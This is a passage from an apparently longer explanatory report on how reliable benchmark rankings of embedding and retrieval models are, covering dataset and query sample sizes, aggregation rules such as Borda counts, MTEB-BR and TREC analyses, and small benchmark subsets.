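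The SimLex pairs gave a very different ranking. SymPat came first by a wide margin, although it is third on the full set. Its score of 0.544 is more than three standard errors above its average on random sets of the same size, so chance in drawing the 222 pairs is unlikely to explain it. The other likely source of error is bias, which shifts a score in the same direction no matter how many pairs the designers add by the same method.

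A significance test would not have revealed this. SymPat's lead over the best word2vec model on the SimLex pairs has a p-value of about 0.04 if the two models' similarity scores were uncorrelated, and a smaller one if they were positively correlated. But the test assesses only whether SymPat would also lead on other pairs drawn in the same way, and the SimLex verbs covered a narrower range. They included no verbs from 39 of the 101 main classes in VerbNet, a dictionary that groups verbs by meaning and grammar, and only one verb from each of another 20.

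*SimVerb-3500* attributes the differences in scores largely to its wider coverage. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The paper also notes that developers often tune their models on an entire word-similarity set, which could have raised scores on the older pairs. SymPat's large lead did disappear on the new set, but its exact place there is uncertain. The top three text-only models effectively tied, scoring 0.351, 0.350 and 0.347 on the 3,000 pairs that the paper reserves for testing.

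The ranking looks more stable when it includes models that are easy to separate. Kendall's tau between the model rankings on the full set and on the SimLex pairs is 0.33 for the seven text-only models and 0.71 for all 11. It is higher for all 11 because the other four, which also use dictionaries or paraphrase collections, scored higher than nearly all the text-only models on both sets.

Kovatchev and Lease (2024), in *Benchmark Transparency*, compared scatter and bias more directly. They scored 125 models on SQuAD, a question-answering test, using random tenths of the items and tenths formed by sorting the items by a property such as length or difficulty. Across random tenths, a model's score typically varied by 1.2 points. Across tenths sorted by difficulty, it varied by 12.5 points, and seven of the ten rankings differed significantly from what random sampling would produce. Sorting by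 length had much less effect: scores varied by 1.8 points, and there were only two such rankings. These selections are extreme, since few designers would build a test from only the hardest tenth of their items. Still, the results show that some unbalanced choices of items affect a ranking much more than others.

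## Does averaging over many datasets make a ranking reliable?

Averaging limits how much one unusual dataset can distort a ranking. On the SimLex-999 verbs, SymPat led the best word2vec model by 15 points. If those verbs had been one of 22 equally weighted tests, that lead would have added only 0.7 points to the gap between the two models' averages. But a different choice of 22 tests could give a different average, so a suite's score depends on both the sample of items in each dataset and the sample of datasets in the suite.

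### Two kinds of variance

Suppose two models take $J$ datasets, and the true gap between them varies from dataset to dataset with variance $\tau^2$. Dataset $j$ has $n_j$ items, and the item-by-item differences within it have variance $\sigma_j^2$. If the datasets are independent draws, the variance of the average gap is

$$\text{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\tau^2}{J}+\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j}$$

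The first term comes from the choice of datasets and the second from the choice of items. Adding items to each dataset shrinks only the second term. The table gives the standard error of the average gap, in points, assuming that $\tau$ is 5 points and that exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the items.

| Datasets | 50 items each | 500 items each | 5,000 items each | Unlimited items |
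|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| 22 | 1.72 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 22 datasets, the standard error cannot fall below 1.07 points, however many items each dataset has. A hundred datasets of 50 items each give a smaller standard error than 22 datasets of 500, with fewer than half as many items in total.

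A reader who only wants to know which model is better on these particular datasets can drop the first term. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) does this for VTAB, a suite for image models, by keeping the tasks fixed and redrawing the test items within each one.

Even when scores are averaged over several datasets, one small dataset can supply most of the noise. Longjohn and colleagues give an example in which model B is truly better than model A on a task with 200 questions and equal to it on tasks with 10,000 and 20,000. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from a 5.9-point lead for B to a 1-point lead for A. About 97% of the variance comes from the 200-question task, which has under 1% of the questions but a third of the weight in the average. They also fit a Bayesian model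 that correctly puts B ahead, but this is mostly due to its prior, which already favoured B by 2.5 points and carried the same weight as 4,000 answers per task.

### 93 models on 22 tasks

Stekel's Brazilian Portuguese suite, MTEB-BR, appeared in July 2026 and compares 93 embedding models on 22 tasks. In the MTEB family, a task is a dataset with its scoring rules. The 22 tasks come from only 17 collections of text, and four of the tasks have just 50 or 150 queries each.

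To measure the uncertainty, Stekel uses a task bootstrap, which resamples the 22 tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates every model's average each time. Two models count as separated if the same one is ahead in more than 95% of the resamples. By this rule, the suite separates 78.7% of the 4,278 pairs of models but only about 3% of the pairs with adjacent ranks. The leader, Google's gemini-embedding-001, is separated from 87 of the other 92 models.

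The 78.7% partly reflects how different the models are. Their average scores range from 24.8 to 68.2 points, so many of the comparisons are easy. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten, six have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and only one still does after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

The models fall into roughly a dozen tiers, each a group of models that the suite can't rank against each other. The number of tiers rises from 8 to 15 as the required share of redraws falls from 99% to 90%. The top tier has six models, but the test can't distinguish the sixth from the seventh (p = 0.80). The seventh is in a lower tier because the test separates it from the first and fourth.

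Another reasonable rule gives a different top tier. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, group models whose rank intervals all share at least one rank. Applied to the 95% rank intervals that Stekel published, their rule would put 11 models in the top tier. (They normally use 80% intervals and a different bootstrap.)

Gemini came first in 66% of the redraws and the next model in 13%. Bootstrap redraws favour whichever model led in the original scores, so the 66% isn't the probability that Gemini is the best model. If one of two equally good models happened to lead by one standard error, it would lead again in about 84% of the redraws, but in only half of all new suites. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks each time than the benchmark contains, which gives the observed lead less influence on the result. Their proof that this works is for a number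 of tasks that grows large, so it offers little assurance for a suite of 22.

### Hundreds of tasks

Stekel estimates that ordering adjacent models at the top would take hundreds of tasks. A typical pair in the top six differs by 0.005, or half a point, while the gap varies between tasks by about 0.05, or 5 points. For such a gap to be significant, the suite needs

$$J=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.05}{0.005}\right)^2\approx 384$$

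tasks. Stekel calls this an upper bound because such a small gap may itself be noise. But if the true gap is smaller than the measured one, the number needed is higher. Even if the gap is exactly half a point, 384 tasks have only a 50% chance of detecting it, and 80% power takes about 780.

In the published scores, Gemini leads the second-placed model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, by 1.15 points on average. The table shows the tasks on which each model leads the other by the most.

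| Task | Gemini | Qwen3-8B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels | 40.0 | 27.7 | +12.3 |
| Roles of passages in legal texts | 45.0 | 34.5 | +10.5 |
| Clustering of medical questions | 79.2 | 72.0 | +7.2 |
| Retrieval of tax law | 36.6 | 42.4 | −5.8 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 83.9 | 90.8 | −6.9 |
| Clustering of Wikipedia articles | 67.8 | 79.9 | −12.1 |

Across all 22 tasks, the gaps have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the average gap has a standard error of 1.2 points and the lead isn't significant. A lead of this size would need about 90 tasks to be significant, or about 185 to be detected with 80% power. Removing the emotion and legal-roles tasks shrinks the lead to 0.1 points, and removing the medical clustering task as well puts Qwen ahead.

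The number of tasks needed depends heavily on which two models are compared. Voyage-context-4 leads voyage-3-large by about as much as Gemini leads Qwen, but the standard deviation of its lead across tasks is only about 1.6 points, so about 14 tasks would be enough to detect it with 80% power.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that a higher average is often weak evidence that a model is better. Oh compared pairs of the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards, using three tests. The model with the higher average had to win on more than 60% of the datasets, have an average lead above 0.2 standard deviations of the gap across datasets, and stay ahead when any fifth of the datasets was removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the leading model failed at least one test. For example, Gemini passes the first two tests against Qwen, winning 14 of the 22 tasks with an average lead of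 0.21 standard deviations, but fails the third because removing three tasks can reverse the order.

On MMLU, the share of failures stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. Oh concludes that adding tasks doesn't resolve the instability. That is true of these tests, but largely because of how they are designed. A model that wins 55% of datasets will fail the first test however many datasets there are. Adding datasets makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make the leading model win more consistently.

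### Small tasks and sharp tasks

Quati has 50 queries, and a model's score on it has a standard error of 3.5 points. Because the task counts for 1/22 of the average, it adds only 0.16 points of noise to it. Stekel compares this with the standard error of a model's average when the tasks are redrawn, which is 3.9 points. Much of that 3.9 comes from differences in difficulty that affect all models alike, so the comparison makes Quati's noise look less important than it is. The standard error of the gap between Gemini and Qwen, 1.2 points, is a better comparison, but 0.16 is small beside that too.

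The task bootstrap also accounts for item noise, since the variance it measures between tasks comes from both differences in the true gaps and the limited number of items per task. If item noise gave each task's gap between Gemini and Qwen a standard error of 2 points, unlimited items would lower the standard error of the average gap only from 1.19 to 1.11. For similar models, such as the two from Voyage, item noise could be a much larger share of the total variance.

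Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate models. Stekel measures this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts a model's score as

$$\hat s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the task's difficulty. The discrimination $a$ determines how steeply the score rises with ability. The six retrieval tasks have the highest values, from 1.49 to 2.05, and the set of 259 fact-checked claims has the lowest, 0.47.

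Quati has the third-highest value despite having only 50 queries. The 93 models' scores on it have a standard deviation of 17.5 points, five times the standard error of one score, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.96. On the fact-checking task, the standard deviation is 4.9 points and the standard error is about 3.1, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.6. Quati is the smaller test, but it is better for ranking this broad group of models because their scores differ much more on it.

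Stekel suggests adding harder or more discriminating tasks to separate the top models, rather than more tasks like the current ones. This may not settle which model is best overall. Voyage-context-4 beats Gemini on all six retrieval tasks, by 2.75 points on average, but Gemini leads the suite because of its results on other tasks. Adding twelve retrieval tasks with the same average gap would separate models sharply and put Voyage-context-4 ahead of Gemini, but it would also change what the average measures by giving retrieval more weight.

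### Averages and votes

In a plain average, a task on which scores vary widely has more influence on the ranking than one on which all models score about the same. The Borda count avoids this by treating each dataset as a voter. With $m$ models, the best one on a dataset gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$, and the last gets none. The model with the most points across all datasets comes first. In this invented example, the average and the Borda count have different winners:

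| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70.0 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 62 | 61.3 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 61 | 61 | 57.3 | 2 |

Model B wins the vote because it leads by 2 points on two datasets, although Model A leads by 30 points on the first. As Longjohn and colleagues note, ranks discard the distances between models. A dataset that mostly measures noise also counts as much as a reliable one.

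The Borda count has another weakness on leaderboards with many related models, because adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three of five datasets, so A wins by three points to two. Somebody then submits C, a near-copy of B that always scores slightly lower than B but still beats A wherever B does. A now has six points and B has seven, although neither model has changed. Closely related models are common. For example, Octen-Embedding-8B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

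On MTEB-BR, the choice of rule for combining scores makes little difference. The Borda ranking and the ranking by average have a Kendall's tau of 0.91, so they order about 95% of pairs of models the same way. Gemini is first in both. Weighting the seven task categories equally, instead of the individual tasks, also gives a tau of 0.91 with the original ranking. But all these rankings use the same 22 sets of scores, so their agreement is no evidence that other tasks would give the same order.

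### Fifteen rules and many languages

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, May 2026) varied both the aggregation rule and the datasets. It used results from MTEB's multilingual leaderboard for nine kinds of task in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. It combined five ways of ranking models with three ways of weighting datasets, giving 15 rules. One is the plain average, and others rank models by their distance from an ideal set of scores or by pairwise wins.

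To vary the datasets, they grouped those whose scores across models had a correlation above 0.9. They then picked one dataset at random from each group and repeated this three times.

Agreement with the official leaderboard depended on the kind of task. Correlations were 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, but 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval and 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering. Rankings also depended on how the datasets were weighted. In English, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-4B were in the top ten for eight of the nine kinds of task under most rules, but for only five when the weights favoured datasets whose removal changed the results most.

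The test of dataset choice is limited because it only replaces a dataset with one that scores the models in nearly the same way. In French clustering, three of the four datasets could replace one another, while the fourth was in every selection. The ten English classification datasets all had correlations below 0.9, so every selection contained all ten. The test therefore leaves the selection unchanged when the datasets score the models most differently, which is when the choice of datasets should matter most.

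Many languages also have too few datasets for such a test. German, Hindi and Spanish each had only one clustering dataset, and 798 of the 1,037 languages on the leaderboard had only one dataset of any kind. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues treat each published score as exact, so their analysis leaves out item noise.

### Are the datasets a random sample?

The variance formula assumes that the datasets are a random sample from a larger population. Most benchmark designers, including Stekel, don't choose datasets at random. MTEB-BR includes only texts originally in Portuguese, and Stekel chose tasks to cover different fields, then removed candidates for reasons such as licensing or poor discrimination between models. Six of the 22 tasks use legal or regulatory texts, and none uses conversations or product reviews.

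Some tasks also share texts. The Quati retrieval and reranking tasks use the same collection, and their model rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Overall, though, shared texts are a minor problem here. Grouping the tasks by source with the earlier clustered formula raises the standard error of the gap between Gemini and Qwen by only about 6%. When Stekel dropped four of the overlapping tasks, the new ranking had a tau of 0.97 with the old one, although three of the top ten models changed.

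The larger problem is that redrawing the 22 tasks cannot add a kind of task that the suite lacks. For example, llama-embed-nemotron-8b was the only model in the May 2026 study that ranked consistently well in all five languages. Among the 55 models on both the multilingual MTEB leaderboard and MTEB-BR, it ranks 3rd on the multilingual leaderboard but 49th on MTEB-BR. Stekel traces most of the drop to retrieval and suggests that the multilingual leaderboard relies heavily on English and translated data. Across all 55 models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.75.

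The change of language makes this more than a redraw of datasets, and no bootstrap within either suite could have predicted it. When the tasks aren't a random sample, a task bootstrap is best treated as a sensitivity check. It can show that Gemini's lead depends on a few of the 22 tasks, but its percentages apply to new tasks only if those tasks resemble the existing ones in kind and proportion.

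Someone choosing a model for a single new dataset also needs to know more than the uncertainty of an average. Neuhof and Benjamini construct intervals for a model's rank on a new dataset, assuming that the new dataset comes from the same distribution as the old ones. In their simulations, these intervals didn't get narrower as the number of datasets grew. More datasets make it possible to estimate a model's average performance more precisely, but its performance will still vary from one dataset to another.

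### What leaderboards show

The best-known embedding leaderboard, MTEB, gives users little of this information. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that displays average performance and a score that is higher for models trained on fewer of the benchmark's datasets. Its main text mentions no confidence intervals. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), by outside researchers, gives 90% confidence intervals for MTEB Borda ranks, calculated by resampling both the tasks and the prompt wordings.

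Some related benchmarks report uncertainty. According to Stekel, the Scandinavian Embedding Benchmark gives confidence intervals for ranks, and the French version of MTEB has diagrams that show which models differ significantly. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables, shows intervals for scores but not for ranks. The public leaderboard of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows intervals for how much a score would change with another equally reasonable set of tasks, and the paper compares models with paired tests.

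A leaderboard that shows only score intervals omits many of the differences between models that paired tests can detect. On MTEB-BR, Gemini's 95% interval (60.6 to 75.3) overlaps with that of the 15th-ranked model, Linq-Embed-Mistral (56.1 to 72.7), but Gemini is clearly ahead in the paired redraws.

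## How many queries does a retrieval test need, and can a small subset do?

The items in a retrieval test are its queries, so doubling Quati's 50,000 documents would make the searches harder but would not make the average over its 50 queries more precise.

Retrieval tests have few queries because each one takes a lot of human work. Somebody has to decide which documents are relevant, and nobody can read 50,000 documents per query. Organisers usually reduce the work by pooling, which means they collect the top results from many search systems and assessors judge only those. The best-known pooled tests come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST has co-sponsored since 1992. A TREC test traditionally has 50 queries, called topics because each comes with a description of what the searcher wants. Kutlu, Elsayed and Lease (2017) report in *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost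 Information Retrieval Evaluation* that NIST traditionally spent about four hours constructing each topic.

### How often do two query sets disagree?

Long before TREC existed, researchers doubted that 50 queries were enough. In 1975 Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen wrote that fewer than 75 queries had no real value, that 250 were the acceptable minimum and that some purposes needed more than 1,000. Buckley and Voorhees were less strict in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (2000), but they warned that precision at 10 (the share of relevant documents among the first ten results) needs many more than 50 queries unless the gap between two systems is very large.

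Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, used TREC results to estimate how often a different query set of the same size would reverse the order of two systems, given the gap between them on the first set. Because a 50-query test yields only two separate halves of 25, they computed error rates for sets of up to 25 queries and extrapolated to larger ones. The rates were "larger than anticipated". Dinçer (2013), in *Design of information retrieval experiments*, quotes their estimate that two systems tested on 50 queries must differ by 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision before one can be 95% confident that another 50 queries would give the same order.

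At each relevant document in a ranked list, one can calculate the share of results up to and including that document that are relevant. Average precision is the average of these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and they come first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision is the average over all queries. A difference of 0.05 is large on this scale. The ten best runs that Dinçer lists from one category of the sixth TREC scored between 0.173 and 0.216, so no two differed by as much as 0.05.

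The threshold also gives a rough idea of how much gaps vary between queries. If the gap between two systems has standard deviation $\sigma_d$ across queries, the gaps on two separate sets of $n$ queries differ by noise with standard deviation $\sigma_d\sqrt{2/n}$. Without other knowledge about the systems, the chance that the second set reverses a measured gap $g$ is then about

$$P(\text{reversal})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_d\sqrt2}\right)$$

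where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 5% chance, $g$ has to be $2.33\,\sigma_d/\sqrt n$. Putting in 0.055 and 50 queries gives a $\sigma_d$ of about 0.17. A separate estimate by Webber, Moffat and Zobel, that 50 queries can reliably detect true differences of 0.06 to 0.08, implies nearly the same value if "reliably" means 80% power. The table uses 0.17 and gives gaps in points, or hundredths.

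| Queries | Standard error of the gap | Measured gap that a second set would confirm 95% of the time | True gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

These numbers come from old search systems and are only a rough guide for embeddings. Two models that succeed and fail on the same queries have a smaller $\sigma_d$. Dinçer found that the number of queries needed for a significant result ranged from 10 to 722, depending on the pair of systems. His average threshold for 50 queries was also lower, at 0.035, partly because he required the gap to differ significantly from zero, which takes 1.96 standard errors, while agreement with a second set takes 2.33. Adjusting for this only raises his threshold to 0.042, so the two studies must also have found different amounts of variation in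 the gaps.

### More queries or more judgments?

With a fixed budget, organisers can judge many documents for a few queries or a few documents for many queries. Sanderson and Zobel (2005), in *Information retrieval system evaluation*, recommended using more queries and judging fewer documents for each, and most later studies supported this. Kutlu and colleagues objected that these studies chose queries at random and mostly ignored the cost of writing them.

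The second objection is easy to check with the judging times they cite. Assessors took a median of 13 seconds per document when they judged 16 documents for a query, and 9 seconds when they judged 128, presumably because they got to know the subject. If a query takes five minutes to write, 1,000 hours of work are enough for about 7,100 queries with 16 judgments each or 2,500 with 128. If it takes four hours, the same 1,000 hours are enough for about 250 or 230, so judging more documents per query barely reduces the number of queries. Kutlu and colleagues likewise found shallow judging preferable when a query took up to five minutes to write, and deep judging increasingly preferable above that.

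### Sakai's calculation

Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*, turned the choice of 50, 250 or 1,000 into a calculation that organisers can do before they write any queries. They decide on the false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the acceptable chance $\beta$ of missing a real gap, and the smallest gap that matters. They then divide this gap by the standard deviation of the score differences, estimated from an earlier test, to get an effect size $D$. For a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error, the number of queries is

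$$n\approx\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta}}{D}\right)^2+\frac{z_{\alpha/2}^2}{2}$$

where $z_P$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $P$. With the usual 5% and 80% power, this is $7.85/D^2+1.9$. It is the same rule of 2.80 standard errors that applied to accuracy, plus about two queries because the t-test has to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

For $D=0.5$ the formula gives 33.3 queries. A more exact calculation gives 79.5% power for 33 queries and 80.8% for 34, so reaching 80% power takes 34. An effect size of 0.2 takes 199 queries, and 0.1 takes 787.

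The number of queries a test needs depends heavily on the metric. For average precision on news searches, Sakai estimated the variance of one system's scores at 0.0471 when the metric covers the first 1,000 results and 0.0835 when it covers only the first ten. Sakai doubles each figure to get the variance of the difference between two systems. Detecting a gap of 5 points then takes about 300 queries with the longer list and 530 with the shorter one. Embedding tests mostly use nDCG@10, which also covers only the first ten results.

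Both figures are probably too high for a paired test. Doubling the variance treats the two systems' scores as uncorrelated, although hard queries tend to be hard for both. Sakai did this on purpose, preferring too many queries to too few. If the correlation were 0.7, the test would need about 90 queries instead of 300, the same number that a $\sigma_d$ of 0.17 gives. But a test usually has to compare more than two systems. Analysis of variance tests whether any of several systems differ, but not which ones. By Sakai's approximation for it, detecting a 5-point difference between the best and worst of ten systems takes about 590 queries under the cautious variance.

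### A leaderboard with thousands of queries

Microsoft built MS MARCO, a set of search tasks, from Bing queries and labelled roughly one relevant result per query, which avoided the expense of judging many results for each. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, studied its leaderboards when rankers based on the language model BERT were still fairly new. The document leaderboard had 5,793 public queries. Every entrant also ran 45 private queries that didn't count towards the public score. The main metric was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result comes second, and so on.

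In 1,000 redraws of the public queries, the leading document run came first 91.2% of the time and never fell below third. The researchers also split the queries into random halves, 100 times, and compared every pair of runs on both. With nDCG@10 and a t-test, the halves agreed on both the winner and the significance of the gap for 91.8% of pairs. They contradicted each other, with different winners and at least one significant result, for only 0.1%. (The remaining 8.1% were partial agreements, such as the same winner with a significant gap in one half only.)

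On the 45 private queries, the same leading run had an expected rank of fourth by reciprocal rank and third by nDCG@10. With the TREC assessors' more detailed labels for these queries, it fell to fifth and sixth, respectively.

Forty-five queries are too few to show that the entrants had overfitted the public queries, or that the public winner wasn't really the best. If the queries were of the same kind, the standard error of a gap would be about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793. Here they differed somewhat, because NIST had picked queries that were neither too easy nor too hard. Some competing runs may also have trained on the previous year's TREC labels. Craswell and colleagues argue that a run which led only through overfitting would probably not be in the top five of forty on new queries, which seems right. The official baseline was significantly worse than the leading run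 under every combination of queries, labels and metric, so the private set was large enough to show big differences.

### Removing documents and removing queries

Documents also add to the computing time of a retrieval test for embedding models, because the model has to embed every one. The original English MTEB could take two days on an A100 GPU even for a moderately large model. Enevoldsen and colleagues cut this to about three hours on a newer H100 for a model with 7 billion parameters, partly by shrinking the retrieval sets.

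Each reduced collection combines the 250 documents per query ranked highest by a pool of BM25, which matches words, and two embedding models. Each set is capped at 1,000 random queries, so a reduced collection has at most 250,000 documents, while the largest original collection had more than 5 million.

Only the cap on queries increases the sampling error. Cutting 5,793 queries to 1,000 would multiply the standard error by 2.4, but at a $\sigma_d$ of 0.17 the standard error of the gap between two models would still be only about half a point. Removing documents can bias the results in a new model's favor, because the removed documents may include irrelevant ones that it would have returned but that none of the three pooling models ranked highly. Enevoldsen and colleagues saw negligible differences in scores and no changes in rank among the models they checked. After they replaced each English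 task with its smaller version, the suite's model ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the original. They then dropped whole tasks whose scores a regression could predict from scores on the other tasks.

Nano sets go much further. NanoBEIR, which the company Zeta Alpha introduced in 2024, reduces each of 13 datasets from BEIR, a suite of English retrieval tests, to about 50 queries and at most 10,000 documents. Tateno (2026), in *HAKARI-Bench*, extends the idea to 551 tasks in 43 languages, with about 50 to 200 queries each. Some of these are existing Nano sets. For those rebuilt from MTEB and MMTEB, the procedure is:

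1. Select up to 200 distinct queries that have at least one relevant document.
2. Include all the relevant documents for these queries.
3. Add documents that the original dataset explicitly labels as irrelevant, taking them from the queries in turn.
4. Fill the remaining places, up to about 10,000 documents, in the order of the original collection.

The last step tends to make searches easier, because a model will rarely mistake an arbitrary document for a right answer. On a version of FEVER, a fact-checking set, the models' official scores ranged from 27.5 to 92.9, but their Nano scores ranged from 74.1 to 99.1. Averaged over tasks, Nano scores were about 7 points below the official ones for MMTEB and about 7 points above for MTEB. Tateno therefore warns against comparing the scores themselves and offers the sets for ranking models.

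| | MMTEB retrieval | MTEB retrieval, version 2 | BEIR, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 | 18 | 19 |
| Tasks | 18 | 10 | 13 |
| Spearman correlation between Nano and official ranking | 0.975 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| 95% interval | 0.915–0.995 | 0.912–0.998 | 0.882–0.997 |
| Median change of rank | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest change of rank | 4 | 2 | 3 |

### Does the small set rank models like the full set?

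For a developer who wants to know whether a new model is roughly among the best or whether last night's change broke something, these correlations are good news. They are much weaker evidence about models with similar scores. Suppose the small set puts the top five of 24 models in exactly the reverse order and ranks the other 19 correctly. The squared rank differences add up to 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40, and the Spearman correlation is

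$$1-\frac{6\times40}{24\times575}=0.983$$

That is higher than the 0.975 measured for MMTEB, even though the small set ordered all ten pairs of the best models wrongly. The real errors were not concentrated among the best models, and the top model was the same in both rankings for MMTEB and for MTEB. But a median change of 1 means at least half the models moved by one place or more in those two comparisons.

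The correlation is high partly because the models differ so much, for the same reason that a whole leaderboard is more reliable than its top ten. The intervals in the table come from redrawing the models, not the queries, so they measure how much the correlation depends on which 18 to 24 models took part and don't correct for the large differences between models. Tateno acknowledges that the analysis leaves out the variation from drawing other queries and documents for the Nano sets. Building each set several times from different random draws would measure that variation.

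Agreement with the full set overstates a subset's reliability, as it does for random halves of a test, because the subset and the full set share queries. With a random 200 of 300 queries and a $\sigma_d$ of 17 points, the gap between two models on the subset typically differs from the gap on the full set by $17\sqrt{1/200-1/300}$, or 0.7 points. But the gap on the full set has a standard error of 1.0 point, and most of that error carries over to the subset. The subset's gap is typically 1.2 points from the true gap, so comparing the subset with the full set makes it look almost twice as precise as it is. In the extreme case, if a Nano version of Quati kept all 50 queries and dropped only documents, its ranking might match the original perfectly, but both could still be wrong about the best model.

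The correlations are also for averages over 10 to 18 tasks. At the same $\sigma_d$, the gap between two models has a standard error of 2.4 points on one 50-query task, but about 0.7 on the average of 13 such tasks (treating the choice of tasks as fixed). Good agreement on the average therefore doesn't justify choosing a model for legal search by its score on one small legal set.

Tateno redrew the tasks within each benchmark 2,000 times and found a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points for each of 33 embedding models. The leader, 1.1 points ahead, kept first place in every redraw, while the models in second to fourth place, about 0.1 points apart, swapped places in 31% to 45% of redraws. Tateno advises readers not to rank models less than 1 point apart. That margin is reasonable for the average over all 35 benchmarks, but it would have to be several times larger for a single Nano set.

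### Good subsets and bad ones

The small sets discussed so far were random or nearly so, and 20 well-chosen queries might do better than 20 random ones. Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009) tested this in *A few good topics* by comparing the best, average and worst subsets of each size. The best subsets ranked systems very similarly to the full set, with far fewer queries.

Researchers have found small subsets of queries that reproduce the full ranking of models, but they needed the full results to find them. Fifty queries contain about 10 billion different subsets of ten, so some will match the full ranking by luck, and others will rank the models very differently. If two models tie on 50 queries and the gap per query has a standard deviation of 17 points, the ten queries that most favour model A give it a lead of about 23 points. Another ten give model B a similar lead, so anyone who picks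 the queries after seeing the results can make either model come out ahead.

Luck isn't the whole explanation, though, because Berto, Mizzaro and Robertson later found that a subset chosen for one group of systems can also work for another. In *Cheap IR Evaluation*, Roitero (2020) examined larger query sets and statistical significance, and found that a well-chosen subset could rank systems as accurately as the full set but missed some of the significant differences. The formula for power predicts this, because a test on 20 queries has only 20 differences to work with, even if the queries were chosen to preserve the order of the averages. Some fairly large subsets still ranked the systems badly.

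A useful method has to choose the queries before anyone judges them. Kutlu and colleagues trained a program on older test collections to do this. It adds one query at a time, using 63 features of how the systems' results for a query relate to each other, and needs no relevance judgments for the new collection. On two TREC collections, it consistently did better than random selection and an earlier method, and its relative advantage was greatest with the fewest queries. These results are decent evidence that selection can save money. But the systems in both collections came from the same period, so they provide little evidence about whether the chosen queries would suit a very different kind of model.

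### Choosing items by difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives a more explicit reason for preferring some items to others. Stekel applied it to whole tasks, but its usual subject is the single item. The same formula then gives the probability $p$ that a model of ability $\theta$ correctly answers an item with difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$. The information that the item gives about the model's ability is

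$$I(\theta)=a^2\,p(1-p)$$

and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. Since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, an item is most useful for models that have an even chance of getting it right.

An item with $a=2$ whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives $4\times0.25=1$ unit of information. With $a=0.5$ it gives 0.0625, so one sharp item is worth 16 blunt ones. But if the model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of the sharp item, $p$ rises to 0.98 and the information falls to 0.07. An item that separated last year's models very well may be almost useless for this year's. (Retrieval scores such as nDCG@10 are graded, so they need an extended version of the model, but the same trade-off applies.)

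To shorten a benchmark, researchers can collect item-by-item results from many earlier models and fit a statistical model that estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They then pick the informative items, or group items with similar results across models and keep one from each group. They test a new model on only these items and use the statistical model to predict its score on the rest.

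*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated language models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected ones, with an average error of about 2 points. For a model with 70% accuracy, a plain average over 100 random questions would have an average error of about 3.7 points, and reducing that to 2 would take roughly 330 questions. Selecting the questions therefore reduces the number needed by about two thirds, but an average error of 2 points is still too large to rank two models that are 1 point apart.

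Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods for estimating a model's full benchmark score from a subset of items. Most of them did worse than a simple alternative, which draws items at random and predicts the remaining scores with a regression on earlier models' results. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction, not the choice of items. All the methods worked best for models similar to the earlier ones. When the new models were more accurate than any the methods had seen, no existing method consistently beat the plain average over a random sample. The paper's own method did, but only modestly, and it too relied on similarity between models. A developer with a new kind of embedding model is in this position, and would do better to add more randomly drawn queries.

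## How much data does a probe need?

A probe's score depends on the texts used to train and test the classifier, so the same embeddings would get a slightly different score with different training texts.

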